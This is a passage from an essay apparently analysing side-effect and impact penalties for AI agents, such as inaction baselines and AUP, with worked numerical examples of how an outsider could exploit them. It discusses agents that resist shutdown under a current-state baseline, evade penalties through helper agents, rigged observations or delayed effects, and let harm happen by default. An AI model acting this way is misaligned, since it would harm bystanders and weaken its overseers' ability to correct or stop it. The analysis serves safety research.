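Vika proposed keeping the initial inaction baseline and changing the task reward. The designer would reward the agent in every state where the task remains done, for example 1 for each step with the vase intact and 0 otherwise, instead of rewarding it once for lifting the vase. She argued that a task reward can't list everything an agent should avoid, but it is reasonable to expect it to describe what the agent should achieve.

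In the belt example, the designer could spread the reward of 50 over 20 steps, at 2.5 per step. With λ = 1, keeping the vase off the belt earns a net 1.5 per step, or 30 in total. Putting it back in step 3 earns 5 in reward and loses 4 in penalties, a net of 1, so the agent keeps it off the belt. With λ = 3, the agent would lose 0.5 for every step the vase is off the belt, so it never lifts the vase. Spreading the reward eliminates the cycle of rescue and destruction if the deviation per step stays the same, but it can still leave the agent paralyzed.

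Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm. Suppose the only place to keep the vase is in front of a fire exit, and blocking the exit adds 1 to the deviation at every step. At λ = 1, the agent would still earn a net 0.5 per step, so it would leave the vase there. They also point out that many tasks have no clear finished state and instead give rewards at various times. An agent that continues to earn rewards after finishing also has a new reason to prevent people from shutting it down. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved and that solving it requires a new baseline.

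The trader can exploit a simpler gap in the task reward. If the depot rewards the robot for every step in which the belt is clean, the robot still earns that reward after crushing the cabinet. To close it, the designer would have to include the cabinet in the task reward, but the trader can target other property that the designer never thought of.

Lindner and colleagues suggested using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would leave alone any effects of the completed task and could offset all others. They proposed this for tasks with a definite goal state and did not settle how to handle other tasks. Under this rule, the agent would keep the vase whole and could still close the door. But the robot could also crush the cabinet, because stopping the belt, not getting it clean, saved the cabinet.

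### Choosing when the baseline restarts

Vika's other proposal is for cases where the designer can't reward the finished state. Whenever the agent receives a task reward, the inaction baseline restarts from the current state, so the agent is compared with a world where it does nothing from that point on. Once the agent has lifted the vase and collected its reward, the new baseline contains an intact vase. The agent then gets no further penalty for keeping the vase, but is penalized if it breaks it.

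The proposal assumes that rewards are rare and that the agent receives no small rewards for progress. It also needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. Vika described the result as a hybrid of the initial and stepwise baselines. It is the initial inaction baseline if no reward ever arrives, and effectively the stepwise baseline if a reward arrives at every step.

The restart rule implies that someone who controls when the reward arrives can manipulate the agent, though her post doesn't discuss this case. Suppose a clerk has to sign for the rescued vase before the agent earns its 50, and the episode can last as long as the clerk likes. At λ = 1, each step of delay adds 1 to the agent's penalty. If the vase must still be off the belt when the clerk signs, a delay of more than 50 steps makes the rescue not worth attempting, which brings back paralysis. If the clerk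 grants the reward even when the vase has since broken, a delay of more than four steps brings back offsetting, because the agent incurs a smaller penalty by putting the vase back while it waits.

An early reward can reduce the agent's total penalty for harm. Suppose a shortcut earns the agent an extra 5 but breaks a fixture in step 1 of a 20-step episode. Without a baseline restart, the broken fixture adds a total penalty of 20 at λ = 1, so the agent takes the longer route. If a customer triggers a reward immediately after the breakage, the baseline restarts and includes the broken fixture from then on. The penalty is then 1 for that step and perhaps another 1 when the rollouts are compared. The agent takes the shortcut because it gains 5 and loses at most 2.

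The customer can also prevent offsetting that people want. If the agent receives a reward after opening the front door but before closing it, the rollout at the restart gives the agent a penalty of 3 for the vase. The new baseline then contains an open door and a vase that the wind will break. Closing the door lowers the agent's score by 1 and no longer reduces any penalty, so the agent leaves it open.

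Raising λ would discourage the shortcut, but it would also increase the agent's penalty for each step the clerk delays. The designer could instead restart the baseline only at rewards that outsiders can't trigger or postpone. That is difficult if the agent's customers decide when a job is finished.

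## A car approaching a red light, where harm is already under way

With the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent loses points for an effect only once, when it takes the action that causes the effect. This removes its reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt. In her 2020 post, Vika showed that the baseline also removes the agent's reason to prevent harm it has already set in motion.

### The drive, one state at a time

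In her example, an agent has to drive along a straight road from point A to point B and earns a reward for arriving. It must accelerate to start, but the car then travels at a constant speed even if the agent does nothing. Along the way there is a red light, and a pedestrian is crossing.

Vika gives no figures, so suppose arriving earns 10, stopping at the light loses 1 for the delay, and λ = 4. The deviation is 1 if the pedestrian's fate differs between two inaction rollouts. One rollout starts from the state after the agent's action, and the other starts from the state the agent would be in if it had done nothing.

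| Action | Pedestrian in rollout after the action | Pedestrian in baseline rollout | Penalty, losses only | Penalty, losses and gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate from A | hit | unhurt | 4 | 4 |
| Keep going at the light | hit | hit | 0 | 0 |
| Stop at the light | unhurt | hit | 0 | 4 |
| Accelerate again once the road is clear | unhurt | unhurt | 0 | 0 |

The agent loses 4 for the predicted collision as soon as it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. From then on, hitting the pedestrian is the default. Running the light scores 10 − 4 = 6. Stopping scores 9 − 4 = 5 if the penalty covers only losses, and 9 − 4 − 4 = 1 if it also covers gains. The agent therefore runs the light in both cases.

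When the penalty counts only losses, no value of λ makes the agent stop for the pedestrian. Running the light scores 10 − λ, stopping scores 9 − λ and staying at A scores 0, so the agent runs the light when λ is below 10 and stays at A when λ is above 10.

A better deviation measure can make things worse. Vika pointed out that relative reachability and attainable utility count killing a pedestrian as a larger effect than startling a pigeon, because it eliminates more options. The agent is therefore penalized more for setting up the worse collision. But if the measure also counts gains, the agent is penalized more for braking to save a pedestrian than for braking to spare a pigeon, because saving the pedestrian departs further from the default.

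As with the open door, the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both useful and harmful offsetting. With the initial inaction baseline and a single penalty at the end instead, running the light still scores 6, but stopping scores 9, because the pedestrian is unhurt in the baseline world, where the car never left A.

### What the rollouts catch and what they miss

Without rollouts, the agent would never be penalized for the collision or for dropping a vase from a tower. Rollouts detect both effects.

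How much they catch depends on how far ahead they look. Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts at a single future step, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues replaced this with a weighted average over all future steps:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ V(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state after k steps of doing nothing from s, V is the value of that state by whatever standard the deviation measure uses, and γ is a discount factor below 1. If V is 1 while a vase is whole and 0 once it breaks, an action that will break the vase m steps later has a deviation of γᵐ.

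With γ = 0.99, the deviation is 0.97 for a vase that breaks after 3 steps, 0.37 after 100 steps and less than 0.01 after 500. An outsider who wants a robot to destroy something could therefore delay the destruction. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for loading a vase onto a belt that leads to a crusher, with λ = 4. On a short belt, the penalty is close to 4 and the robot refuses. If the belt takes 138 steps or more, the penalty falls below 1 and the robot loads the vase. If the penalty compared outcomes at only one future step, the belt would only need to run past that step.

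At the red light, the rollout already predicts the collision correctly, so looking further ahead wouldn't help. But it simulates the agent doing nothing after accelerating, so the agent loses the same 4 even if it intends to stop. Lindner and colleagues suggested using a different policy for these forecasts, such as the agent's own. An agent that planned to stop would then lose nothing for accelerating, and if only losses counted, it would score 9 for stopping and 6 for running the light.

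The agent would still have to stick to its plan. Once the car is moving, the penalty for accelerating is in the past, and stopping loses 1 while driving on loses nothing, so an agent that reconsidered at the light would drive on. Armstrong made a related point in a comment on Vika's post, calling the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent.

### Harm placed in the agent's path

In Vika's example, the pedestrian is there by chance, and the agent receives a penalty of 4 for endangering her. A manipulator can remove even that penalty by introducing the danger after the car has set off. The invented cases below apply the same definitions.

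The trader from the storeroom wants to wreck his rival's handcart, so he waits until the car is moving and then pushes the handcart into the road. When the agent accelerated, both rollouts showed an empty road, so the deviation was 0. Now the handcart is in the way, and doing nothing will wreck it. Hitting it scores 10, while stopping scores 9, or 5 if the measure counts gains.

This follows from the decision rule for any deviation measure that gives 0 when two states are identical. Doing nothing is then always free, so the agent prevents the harm only if

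r(prevent) − r(no-op) > λ · d(prevent)

The right side is never negative. If prevention takes any time away from the task, the left side is negative and the agent lets the harm happen, however large it is. Raising λ cannot change this, and makes prevention less attractive if the measure counts gains.

The trader has to surprise the agent. If the agent predicted that he would push the handcart out once the car moved, it would lose 4 for accelerating, as in Vika's example. It still wouldn't stop at the handcart, but with a large enough λ, it would stay at A. If it thought there was a 10% chance of the trader doing this, its expected loss would be 0.4, too little to stop it from setting out.

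He could avoid the need for surprise by driving the car toward the handcart himself and then handing over control. The car would already be moving when the agent started, so the agent would have taken no earlier action. Lindner and colleagues describe a version without manipulation, in which an agent takes over a moving car from a human. They use it to show that the initial inaction baseline can also be unsafe, because doing nothing from the start means letting the car keep moving.

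The table below gives the scores for hitting the handcart and for stopping, counting only losses. The agent receives the penalty once, at the end, under the initial inaction and starting-state baselines.

| How the danger arises | Stepwise: hit / stop | Initial inaction: hit / stop | Starting state: hit / stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcart already in the road | 6 / 5 | 6 / 9 | 6 / 9 |
| Trader pushes it out after the car sets off | 10 / 9 | 6 / 9 | 6 / 9 |
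| Trader hands over a moving car | 10 / 9 | 10 / 9 | 6 / 9 |

Only the starting-state baseline makes the agent stop in all three cases, because the handcart was intact when the agent started. But that baseline also gives the agent a reason to obstruct people who change the scene legitimately.

The designer of a real car would surely add a collision penalty to the task reward, but couldn't add one for every harm an outsider might arrange.

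Vika notes that the stepwise baseline has the Markov property, meaning that the agent can compute it from the previous state alone, without knowing how that state came about. This is convenient, but it also helps the trader, because an agent that somebody placed in a danger faces the same penalties from then on as one that caused it. The initial inaction baseline lacks the Markov property because it depends on how many steps have passed since the start.

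Vika suggested two ways to restore it. The designer could sample one baseline state from the initial inaction rollout, or calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's plan with inaction. When a commenter asked how the single penalty would work in practice, she proposed simulating both for a random number of steps and comparing the results. That simulation requires a complete model of the environment, while an inaction rollout only has to predict the effects of the no-op. Neither change would help after a handover, because the inaction baseline would still start with the car moving.

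### A safe default for the road

Lindner and colleagues argue that inaction can be disastrous in tasks that require continuous control, such as driving, although a cleaning robot can usually stop without hurting anyone. They say the baseline should represent a safe policy, and that designers must find such a baseline before they can use impact penalties for these tasks.

In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues don't require the baseline to be safe, since it is meant to filter out harm the agent didn't cause. This reasoning works when the agent starts from rest and the baseline runs from that point, but not for the stepwise baseline at the red light, where the agent itself put the car in motion. After a handover, the agent didn't start the danger, but a designer would still want it to brake.

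It isn't even clear what doing nothing means on a road. Suppose we want to measure how much other drivers affect you. If doing nothing means that they all fall asleep at the wheel, the baseline contains accidents and a huge traffic jam, so ordinary drivers count as having an enormous effect on you just by staying awake. A defender of inaction baselines could instead define doing nothing as never leaving the garage. But then the roads in the baseline are always empty, and other drivers count as affecting you whenever you can't go at 120 miles an hour. This definition also needs a starting time, which is obvious for a training episode but not for a person's life.

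A third possible baseline is what people expected the driver to do. Normal driving then has almost no impact and falling asleep has a large one, which fits most people's intuitions about impact. But a penalty based on expectations would require a lot of subjective information, and people may not have settled expectations about every situation. An outsider could also change the baseline by changing what people expect, for example by announcing that a road will be closed.

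In their earlier paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggested following the road as a better default for a car, though they thought it would be hard to define such a default without tailoring it to the task. Suppose an expert writes a policy that follows the road, obeys traffic lights and brakes for obstacles, and the agent uses it for both the baseline and the rollouts. Accelerating from A then has no penalty because the default policy would stop in time. At the light, running over the pedestrian has a penalty of 4 and scores 6, while stopping has no penalty and scores 9, so the agent stops. It also stops for the trader's handcart, even after a handover, if there is room to brake.

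However, a policy like this gives an outsider more to tamper with than a no-op does. Whoever writes or updates it decides which harms go unpenalized. Someone who can't edit the code may still control what the policy responds to. If it follows painted lines, the trader could repaint them to lead across his rival's pottery display. Driving over the pots would then be the default, and steering around them would take extra time. The designer can inspect the policy and prevent changes to it, but can't secure every road the car will use.

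In the comments on Vika's post, Alexander Turner suggested training a "dumber" inaction policy and using it as the stepwise baseline in every state. This policy would represent what normally happens, and the main agent would try to improve on it. But the people who supply the training examples would help set the default. If the drivers in those examples routinely rolled through a crossing, the trained policy might do the same, and the agent would face no penalty for rolling through too.

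Even a no-op baseline can depend on what the agent has experienced. In their experiments on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues estimated the effects of doing nothing from the agent's own attempts at it, and assumed that nothing would change in states where the agent had never tried it. This worked about as well as an exact model in their small test worlds, but someone who controls what happens during those attempts can influence what the agent later treats as normal.

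### Comparing with the present moment

The commenter adamShimi proposed a simpler solution for the car. The agent could use the current state, in which the pedestrian is still alive, as the baseline and compare the results of braking and driving on against it. Killing her would be a bigger change than braking, so the agent would stop.

Turner replied that he liked this baseline a lot and kept coming back to it, but that it seemed to give the agent strong incentives to avoid shutdown. This puzzled adamShimi, because allowing shutdown seemed to him the lowest-impact choice. Turner explained that the agent is already running and could avoid the shutdown. If it allowed the shutdown, it would lose nearly all its ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. Under the penalty, that loss would count as a large change.

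Suppose λ = 4, a collision and a shutdown each count as a deviation of 1, and the measure covers both losses and gains. The collision and the shutdown will both happen unless the agent acts.

| Choice | Penalty, stepwise inaction | Penalty, current state |
|---|---|---|
| Let the car hit the pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Brake | 4 | 0 |
| Allow the shutdown | 0 | 4 |
| Prevent the shutdown | 4 | 0 |

The penalties are reversed because each baseline treats the collision and the shutdown alike. An agent using stepwise inaction accepts both because they happen by default, while one using the current-state baseline resists both because they change the current state. To make the agent brake for the pedestrian and still accept shutdown, the designer has to add information about which changes people want.

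The current-state baseline also brings back a form of interference. If the storeroom manager starts to move the trader's crates, the agent has a reason to block him. Once he has moved them, their new place is part of the current state, so the agent has no reason to carry them back. The trader could therefore still use the agent to guard his crates, but only if it could block the manager in time.

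### Leaving a trapped person in the vat

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. The experiments in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (January 2025) give some evidence of how an agent with this baseline responds to harm that is already under way.

The tests are based on a Chinese story about the boy Sima Guang, who smashes a water vat to save a child trapped inside. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, loses 0.01 per step and can smash any vats next to it. The side-effect penalty counts only losses relative to the no-op. In one level, a vat with a person inside stands on the shortest route. An agent with no penalty smashed the vat to save time, which freed the person in 98.7% of the last 100 training episodes. With the stepwise penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%, and it was no higher in any of the other three levels with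 a trapped person.

Those agents left the person in the vat because that was the default. The full method therefore adds a separate reward for helping others:

R = (1/N) · Σ [Qᵢ(s′, a) − Qᵢ(s′, no-op)]

Here s′ is the other person's situation. Each Qᵢ is the agent's estimate, learned from its own experience, of the reward it could collect on one of N random goals. The agent gets stuck whenever it enters a vat itself, so it learns that being in one is bad. Because the sum can be positive, the agent gains from improving someone's situation. With both terms, the agent's rescue rate was at least 99.5% in all four levels, and it still avoided vats it had no reason to smash.

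A similar reward could make the car stop at the red light. If saving the pedestrian added 4 at the moment of braking, stopping would be worth 13 from that point and driving on 10. But the agent would then damage property whenever it believed that doing so would save someone, and an outsider could exploit this. In the vat levels, the agent's observations include a marker for the other person's position, so someone who could place a false marker inside a vat could get the agent to smash the vat.

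## Fragile surroundings and scrambled controls that make ordinary actions look costly

A manipulator can stop an agent without changing the baseline, by making the agent's ordinary movements seem to change a great deal. Two published arguments show how this could work. Lindner and colleagues describe surroundings that react strongly to almost anything the agent does, and in 2018 Stuart Armstrong described a device that scrambles the agent's commands. Neither argument involves an adversary, apart from a passing remark by Armstrong about blackmail. The trader's tricks below are invented, but they follow from the definitions.

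### Surroundings that react to every move

In a chaotic environment, a tiny disturbance leads to a very different state later, so a world in which the agent has acted soon differs greatly from one in which it did nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that both inaction baselines compare such worlds, so every action carries a large penalty and the agent stays idle unless λ is small. If λ is small, the agent may do real damage, because the measure doesn't distinguish damage from chaotic change.

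An impact penalty can fall on typical actions, such as moving, or on atypical ones, such as firing an onboard weapon. An agent can do most jobs without firing a weapon, so it doesn't matter much if the penalty rules that out. But an agent that can't move without a large penalty is useless, so a manipulator would want to make the penalty for movement large.

Naiff and Goel give an extreme case in which lifting a finger alters the weather, which delays a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. Nobody wants an agent to weigh such effects, and they suggest counting only the impact it can predict. But a more capable agent can predict more, and Lindner and colleagues expect the incentive to stay idle to grow as an agent becomes better at foreseeing detailed consequences, for example with a powerful physics engine. They don't recommend weaker prediction, since an agent can't avoid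 damage it doesn't foresee.

### How many glasses it takes

Suppose the trader from the storeroom wants to keep a delivery robot in its dock. The robot earns 10 for delivering a box by a careful route. A shorter route earns 12 but wrecks an electrical cabinet, which adds 1 to the deviation. The penalty applies once, at the end, with λ = 4, and the designer has exempted the box from it. The short route scores 12 − 4 = 8, so the robot takes the careful route, which scores 10.

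At night the trader stands wine glasses on the floor around the dock, so close together that the robot can't roll out without breaking them all. Each broken glass adds 0.5 to the deviation. If r is the reward for the careful route, δ the deviation per glass and n the number of glasses, the careful route scores less than staying put when

n > r / (λδ)

Here r/(λδ) = 10/(4 × 0.5) = 5, so six glasses are enough to make staying put the best option. The careful route now scores −2, the short route −4, and staying put 0.

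Switching to another baseline doesn't help. The glasses were whole when the robot started and would stay whole if it did nothing, so all three baselines contain whole glasses. If the penalty applies at every step, the trader needs even fewer glasses under the starting-state and initial inaction baselines, because they count a broken glass again at each step. Under either one, a glass broken at the start of a 20-step shift would add 40 to the robot's penalty.

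Better prediction makes the agent easier to stop. If the robot assigns probability p to each glass breaking, the threshold becomes r/(λδp). A robot with a crude model that puts p at 0.05 keeps working until there are more than 100 glasses, while one that correctly puts p at 1 stops at six. Because the calculation uses the robot's beliefs, plastic glasses that it mistakes for crystal would stop it just as well.

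Under relative reachability without discounting, each glass the robot breaks and can't mend halves the number of states it can still reach, so breaking n glasses gives a deviation of 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. The penalty can therefore never exceed λ, so no number of glasses will stop a robot whose task reward is greater than λ.

That ceiling creates a different problem. Suppose λ = 8 under this measure. With no glasses, wrecking the cabinet halves the reachable states and adds a penalty of 4, so the careful route wins 10 to 8. With two glasses in the way, the careful route has a deviation of 0.75 and scores 4. Wrecking the cabinet as well raises the deviation only to 0.875, so the short route wins with 5. The trader has used two cheap glasses to steer the robot into wrecking the cabinet, rather than to paralyze it.

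### Coarser features

The designer's obvious reply is to stop counting glasses one by one. Armstrong and Levinstein warned against describing the world in too much detail. Lindner and colleagues compare this to forecasting online sales, where modeling each potential customer would be counterproductive and broader totals would be enough. If the designer records only whether any glassware is broken, a dozen broken glasses count as one change, so the robot loses 2 and goes to work.

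The trader could respond by using different things, such as a glass, a paint tin, a potted plant and a stack of files, so that each falls under its own heading. Naiff and Goel offer a formula that blocks this too. It defines the deviation as the expected size of the largest change in any one feature, so many small changes count no more than one. The trader would then need a single feature that changes a lot, such as a power switch that the robot can't avoid bumping. If bumping it gives a deviation of 3, the robot loses 12 and stays in its dock. If it gives a deviation of 2, the robot sets out, but wrecking the cabinet now adds no penalty because it is the smaller change, and the short route wins by 4 to 2.

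Lindner and colleagues object that coarser features don't make the environment less sensitive, and that small disturbances can grow until they affect even the coarse features, as they do in the weather. They add that advanced systems may benefit from changing how they represent the world, in which case the designer would no longer control how coarse the features are.

A coarse feature can also fail to separate harmful effects from harmless ones. In another of their examples, an AI runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the total mass of waste it releases. The penalty favors a reaction that produces little waste, even if most of that waste is toxic and another reaction would produce only harmless gas. With a high λ the AI shuts the plant down, and with a low one it risks toxic releases.

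So the designer has to choose features by what people care about, and the size of an effect is a poor guide to that. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, shifting the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. In her AXRP interview, Krakovna again agreed that a useful impact measure probably has to reflect human values. A designer who accepts this could give cheap wine glasses almost no weight. To stop the robot, the trader would then have to put something valuable on the floor, such as his rival's crystal, and the designer would want the robot to refuse to drive over that.

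### Comparing probabilities, or asking someone

Another proposal addresses chaos directly. The usual baseline is a single course of events, and in a chaotic world any action will make events diverge from it. Following a suggestion by Armstrong and Levinstein, Lindner and colleagues propose instead comparing how likely each state is if the agent acts with how likely it is under the baseline, averaged over every disturbance that doesn't come from the agent. If the wind makes next month's weather unpredictable anyway, the chance of rain is about the same whether or not the robot moves, so the penalty for moving largely disappears. In 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that worked this way.

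This would help with the weather but not with the glasses. The chance that they break is close to 0 if the robot stays in its dock and close to 1 if it leaves. The trader's trick relies on predictable damage, which is what an impact penalty is supposed to detect.

Lindner and colleagues also suggest that the agent should treat a high penalty as a sign to ask its designer for feedback, particularly when the penalty conflicts with the task reward. This is the best of the replies for the storeroom. The robot reports that it can't leave without breaking six glasses, and the manager moves them. Nobody has to change the penalty weight, and the manager learns that somebody has been putting glasses on the floor.

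The robot's questions take up the manager's time. If the trader uses new objects every night, the robot does no work until somebody answers. A manager who gets tired of the questions may give the robot general permission to break whatever is near the dock, and the trader can then put the rival's crystal there. Lindner and colleagues mention an existing method that chooses the most informative questions about which features the agent may change. That would reduce the number of questions but not the danger of a careless answer.

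### Lowering the penalty weight

An operator who finds the robot idle in the morning and doesn't know why may lower λ until it moves. The table uses the simple count of damage again and starts from λ = 4.

| Glasses | Careful route at λ = 4 | Robot first moves when λ falls below | Route it then takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | already moving | careful |
| 6 | −2 | 3.33 | careful |
| 9 | −8 | 2.22 | careful |
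| 12 | −14 | 1.71 | short, wrecking the cabinet |

The robot prefers the careful route to the short one only if λ is above 2, because the short route earns 2 more for one unit of damage. It prefers the careful route to staying put only if λ is below r/(δn), which is 20/n. With ten glasses, no value of λ satisfies both conditions. With more than ten, if the operator lowers λ until the robot starts moving, the robot will drive into the cabinet.

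With nine glasses, λ has a safe range, but it is easy to miss. In the storeroom, the trader decides how narrow that range is. An operator who lowers λ by 0.75 at a time goes from 2.5, where the robot is idle, to 1.75, where it wrecks the cabinet. Armstrong and Levinstein feared this kind of jump, and Lindner and colleagues say that other common tuning procedures can also skip the safe range.

Even if the operator finds a safe value of λ, lowering it weakens the penalty on every other kind of harm. Suppose there are six glasses and he settles on λ = 3. The robot leaves its dock and avoids the cabinet, but it now also takes another shortcut that earns 3.5 more and breaks one fixture, which it would not have taken at λ = 4. By choosing the number of glasses, n, the trader has in effect set an upper limit on λ, and the weaker penalty remains even if he then removes the glasses.

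Turner and colleagues described λ as loosely expressing how wrong the designer thinks the task reward may be. Glasses on the floor are no evidence about that, so they give the operator no good reason to change λ.

A fixed limit on impact has the same weakness. Lindner and colleagues note that λ can represent such a limit, since a suitable weight gives the same solution as a constraint. If the robot's limit were 2, passing five glasses would exceed it. Raising the limit to 3 would let the robot pass six glasses, but on a day without glasses it could wreck three cabinets.

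Turner later worked out when an operator can lower the weight gradually without a catastrophic plan suddenly becoming the best one. The answer depends on how much larger a catastrophe's impact is than a reasonable plan's. Suppose the ratio is at least 10 to 1, and the best and worst reasonable plans are 0.3 apart on a utility scale from 0 to 1. Then no catastrophic plan can become optimal until the weight has fallen to a third of the level at which a reasonable plan becomes optimal.

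Fragile objects reduce that ratio because they add the same amount of impact to both kinds of plan. If the impacts are 10 and 1, and the trader's glasses add 4 to each, the ratio falls from 10 to 2.8. His condition then guarantees no margin. The designer may have estimated the ratio correctly for the original storeroom, but the estimate no longer holds after the trader adds his glasses.

### A device that scrambles the controls

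Armstrong's device needs no fragile objects. It exploits how an early version of AUP handled the no-op. Alexander Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) proposed judging each action in a plan by comparing two futures. In one, the agent follows the plan up to that action, then does nothing until the plan's time is over. In the other, it also takes that action before it stops. The penalty adds up how much the two futures differ in what the agent could go on to achieve:

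Penalty = Σ 2^(−ℓ(u)) · |E[Q_u(h_inaction)] − E[Q_u(h_action)]|

The sum runs over a set of goals u. Q_u is the most the agent could expect to achieve on goal u after history h, and ℓ(u) is the length of the goal's description, so simpler goals count for more. The agent scores its own goal from 0 to 1, then subtracts each penalty divided by N × ImpactUnit, where ImpactUnit is the penalty for a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip, and N is the number of units the designer allows.

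One of Turner's examples has four equally weighted goals, with N set to 1 and ImpactUnit to 0.5. Knocking over a paint bucket achieves the agent's goal, worth 1, and changes how well it can achieve one of the four. The penalty is 1/4, or 1/2 after scaling, so the agent nets 0.5 and goes ahead. Walking through a one-way door into a closet changes two of the four and earns nothing. The agent would net −1, so it stays out.

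Armstrong imagined a scrambler between the agent and the rest of the world. It starts switched off. Once the agent switches it on, it replaces each command with another, using a rule that looks random but that the agent knows. If the agent sends command i, the outside world receives command i + f, where f depends on the history so far and the numbering wraps around at the end of the list. The agent can still do whatever it likes by sending the command that the scrambler will turn into the one it wants.

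A robot with three commands is enough to show the effect. It stands two squares from an open stairwell. Command 0 is the no-op, command 1 presses the scrambler's switch, and command 2 rolls the robot forward. For simplicity, f is always 2, and pressing the switch again does nothing.

| Command sent | Motors receive, scrambler off | Motors receive, scrambler on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no-op | roll forward |
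| 1 | press the switch | no-op |
| 2 | roll forward | press the switch |

Suppose the robot considers pressing the switch as the first step of a three-step plan. The penalty uses two goals, each with weight 1/2 and each worth 1 while the robot is on the floor and 0 once it has fallen. It compares two cases. Without the press, the robot sends three no-ops and stays where it is. With the press, it sends two no-ops afterward, the motors receive "roll forward" twice, and the robot falls down the stairs. The penalty is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, the highest possible. With N = 1 and ImpactUnit = 0.05, the scaled penalty is 20, while no task is worth more than 1.

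A real robot that pressed the switch would send command 1 from then on and stand still, and nothing outside the scrambler would change. Armstrong compared the device to translating the agent's actions into another language, and added that somebody could design the rule to maximize the penalty. In the example, setting f to 1 would turn each no-op into a harmless second press, and the penalty would be 0. The device's builder can therefore make the same switch look harmless or catastrophic.

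The high penalty depends on the rollouts. The 2019 AUP formula compares what the agent could attain immediately after each action, so the switch would have no penalty, because the robot can still pursue both goals by sending different commands.

### Turner's reply, and a remark about blackmail

Turner disputed that the scrambler had only a minute impact. The measure assumes that one command means doing nothing, and switching on the device makes the agent less able to follow its programmed plan of doing nothing. He pointed out that scrambling only the other commands would have a penalty of about zero. In the example, if the device swapped commands 1 and 2 and left the no-op alone, the robot would stay on the floor in both comparisons.

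Armstrong called this a valid point but still thought it suggested that the measure was tracking something subtly different from what people assumed. He didn't press the objection, because an agent that overestimates the impact of a harmless action doesn't usually do anything bad as a result. He tentatively made one exception for blackmail, in which somebody offers to keep the scrambler off in return for some utility.

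The definition gives the agent a reason to refuse this offer. If it ignores the blackmailer, the scrambler comes on, and the robot's no-ops take it down the stairs. If it pays, the scrambler stays off and its no-ops leave it on the floor. Paying therefore changes what the robot can attain just as much as pressing the switch did, and has the same scaled penalty of 20. An agent that compared everything with the starting state would be easier to blackmail, because the scrambler was off at the start. (An outsider can also threaten to do harm only if the agent gets on with its work, which needs no scrambler.)

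The greater danger is that somebody else switches the device on without asking for anything. Suppose the trader does this when the robot is one square from the stairwell and is considering only its next step. The no-op always has zero penalty, so the trader's choice of f determines which movement has no penalty. Here, the no-op rolls the robot down the stairs. Command 1 would keep it on the floor, but differs from the no-op on both goals and has a scaled penalty of 20, so the robot sends the no-op and falls.

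A person with that much access to the motors could drive the robot down the stairs himself. But the robot knows about the scrambler and could cancel its effect with one command. The penalty gives it a reason not to, which he couldn't otherwise rely on.

### Tampering with the unit

A manipulator can also exploit the reference action. Turner wanted ImpactUnit to be no larger than the impact of something like making a paperclip, so he penalized the agent for any action that would raise it. He also suggested keeping the smallest nonzero value the agent had ever calculated. Both rules guard against an agent that tries to loosen its own penalty, but they don't stop an outsider from tightening it by lowering ImpactUnit.

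Suppose a useful action has a penalty of 0.02, ImpactUnit is 0.01 and N is 10. The scaled penalty is 0.2, so a task with a reward of 1 is well worth doing. The trader then improves the paperclip machine so much that the agent calculates an impact of 0.001 and lowers ImpactUnit to that value. The scaled penalty rises to 2, which is more than the reward for any task. Even if the designer later replaces the machine, the agent keeps the lower ImpactUnit.

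If ImpactUnit falls to zero, a failsafe adds a penalty of 1.01 to every action except the no-op, forcing the agent to do nothing. Turner suggested that the agent signal when this happens so that people can take it offline. The designer would at least know that something was wrong, whereas an ImpactUnit of 0.001 gives no warning.

### Intent verification

Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists several ways an agent might try to get around the penalty. It might build a device that feeds it observations chosen to make its other goals look unaffected, delay an impact until after the period the penalty covers, or take early steps that cancel a later penalty. Armstrong's main criticism at the time was that the agent could create a helper not bound by the penalty, an argument he developed in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

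Turner's answer was intent verification, in which the agent checks whether each small action in a plan makes its own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. An action that fails this check gets an extra penalty of 1.01. Since the goal is worth at most 1, the agent will never choose a plan that contains such an action. The idea is that an agent honestly pursuing its task needs only steps that advance it. If actions come only in large units, such as going to the store to buy food, a different version of the rule limits the agent to roughly what it would do with no penalty and stops it once the impact becomes too large.

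Armstrong doubted that the rule could tell honest restraint from evasion. He argued that a low-impact agent has to hold back somewhere, for example by telling a paperclip machine to stop after making one. Anyone who examines its plan closely enough will therefore find a step that gives up something the agent could have had. Turner replied that the rule compares each step with doing nothing, not with the best possible plan, and one paperclip is better than none. He acknowledged that he didn't know how far this would hold and that the rule might be too strict.

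Intent verification can only add penalties, so it can't restart an agent that somebody else has paralyzed. It can also prevent the agent from freeing itself. Suppose the robot in the dock could reach out and move the glasses aside one at a time. The test measures only whether this makes the delivery more attainable, ignoring impact. The robot could deliver the box just as well by driving over the glasses, so each glass it moved would add 1.01 to the penalty. Turning off the scrambler, if it had an off switch, would also be penalized, because the robot can do its task with the device on.

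A commenter found another way the rule could produce inaction. If the agent knows for certain that it can carry out its plan later, starting now doesn't make the goal any more attainable, so the first step gets the extra penalty. The agent should therefore wait until the last possible moment. Turner agreed that this would happen in fully predictable environments but didn't expect them to be common. A manipulator could easily keep such an agent idle by extending the deadline each time the last moment approached.

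## Harm that an outsider will do only if the agent acts

In 2018, Alexander Turner described an agent that pushes a vase to the left, after which a person decides to break it. The vase would still be whole if the agent had done nothing, so a simple comparison with inaction penalizes the agent for the breakage. Someone who wanted to influence the agent could threaten to break things whenever it acts, and the agent would count the damage as its own. Turner's examples don't include such a threat, so the threats below are invented, but they follow from his definitions.

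### Separating the agent's effects from other people's

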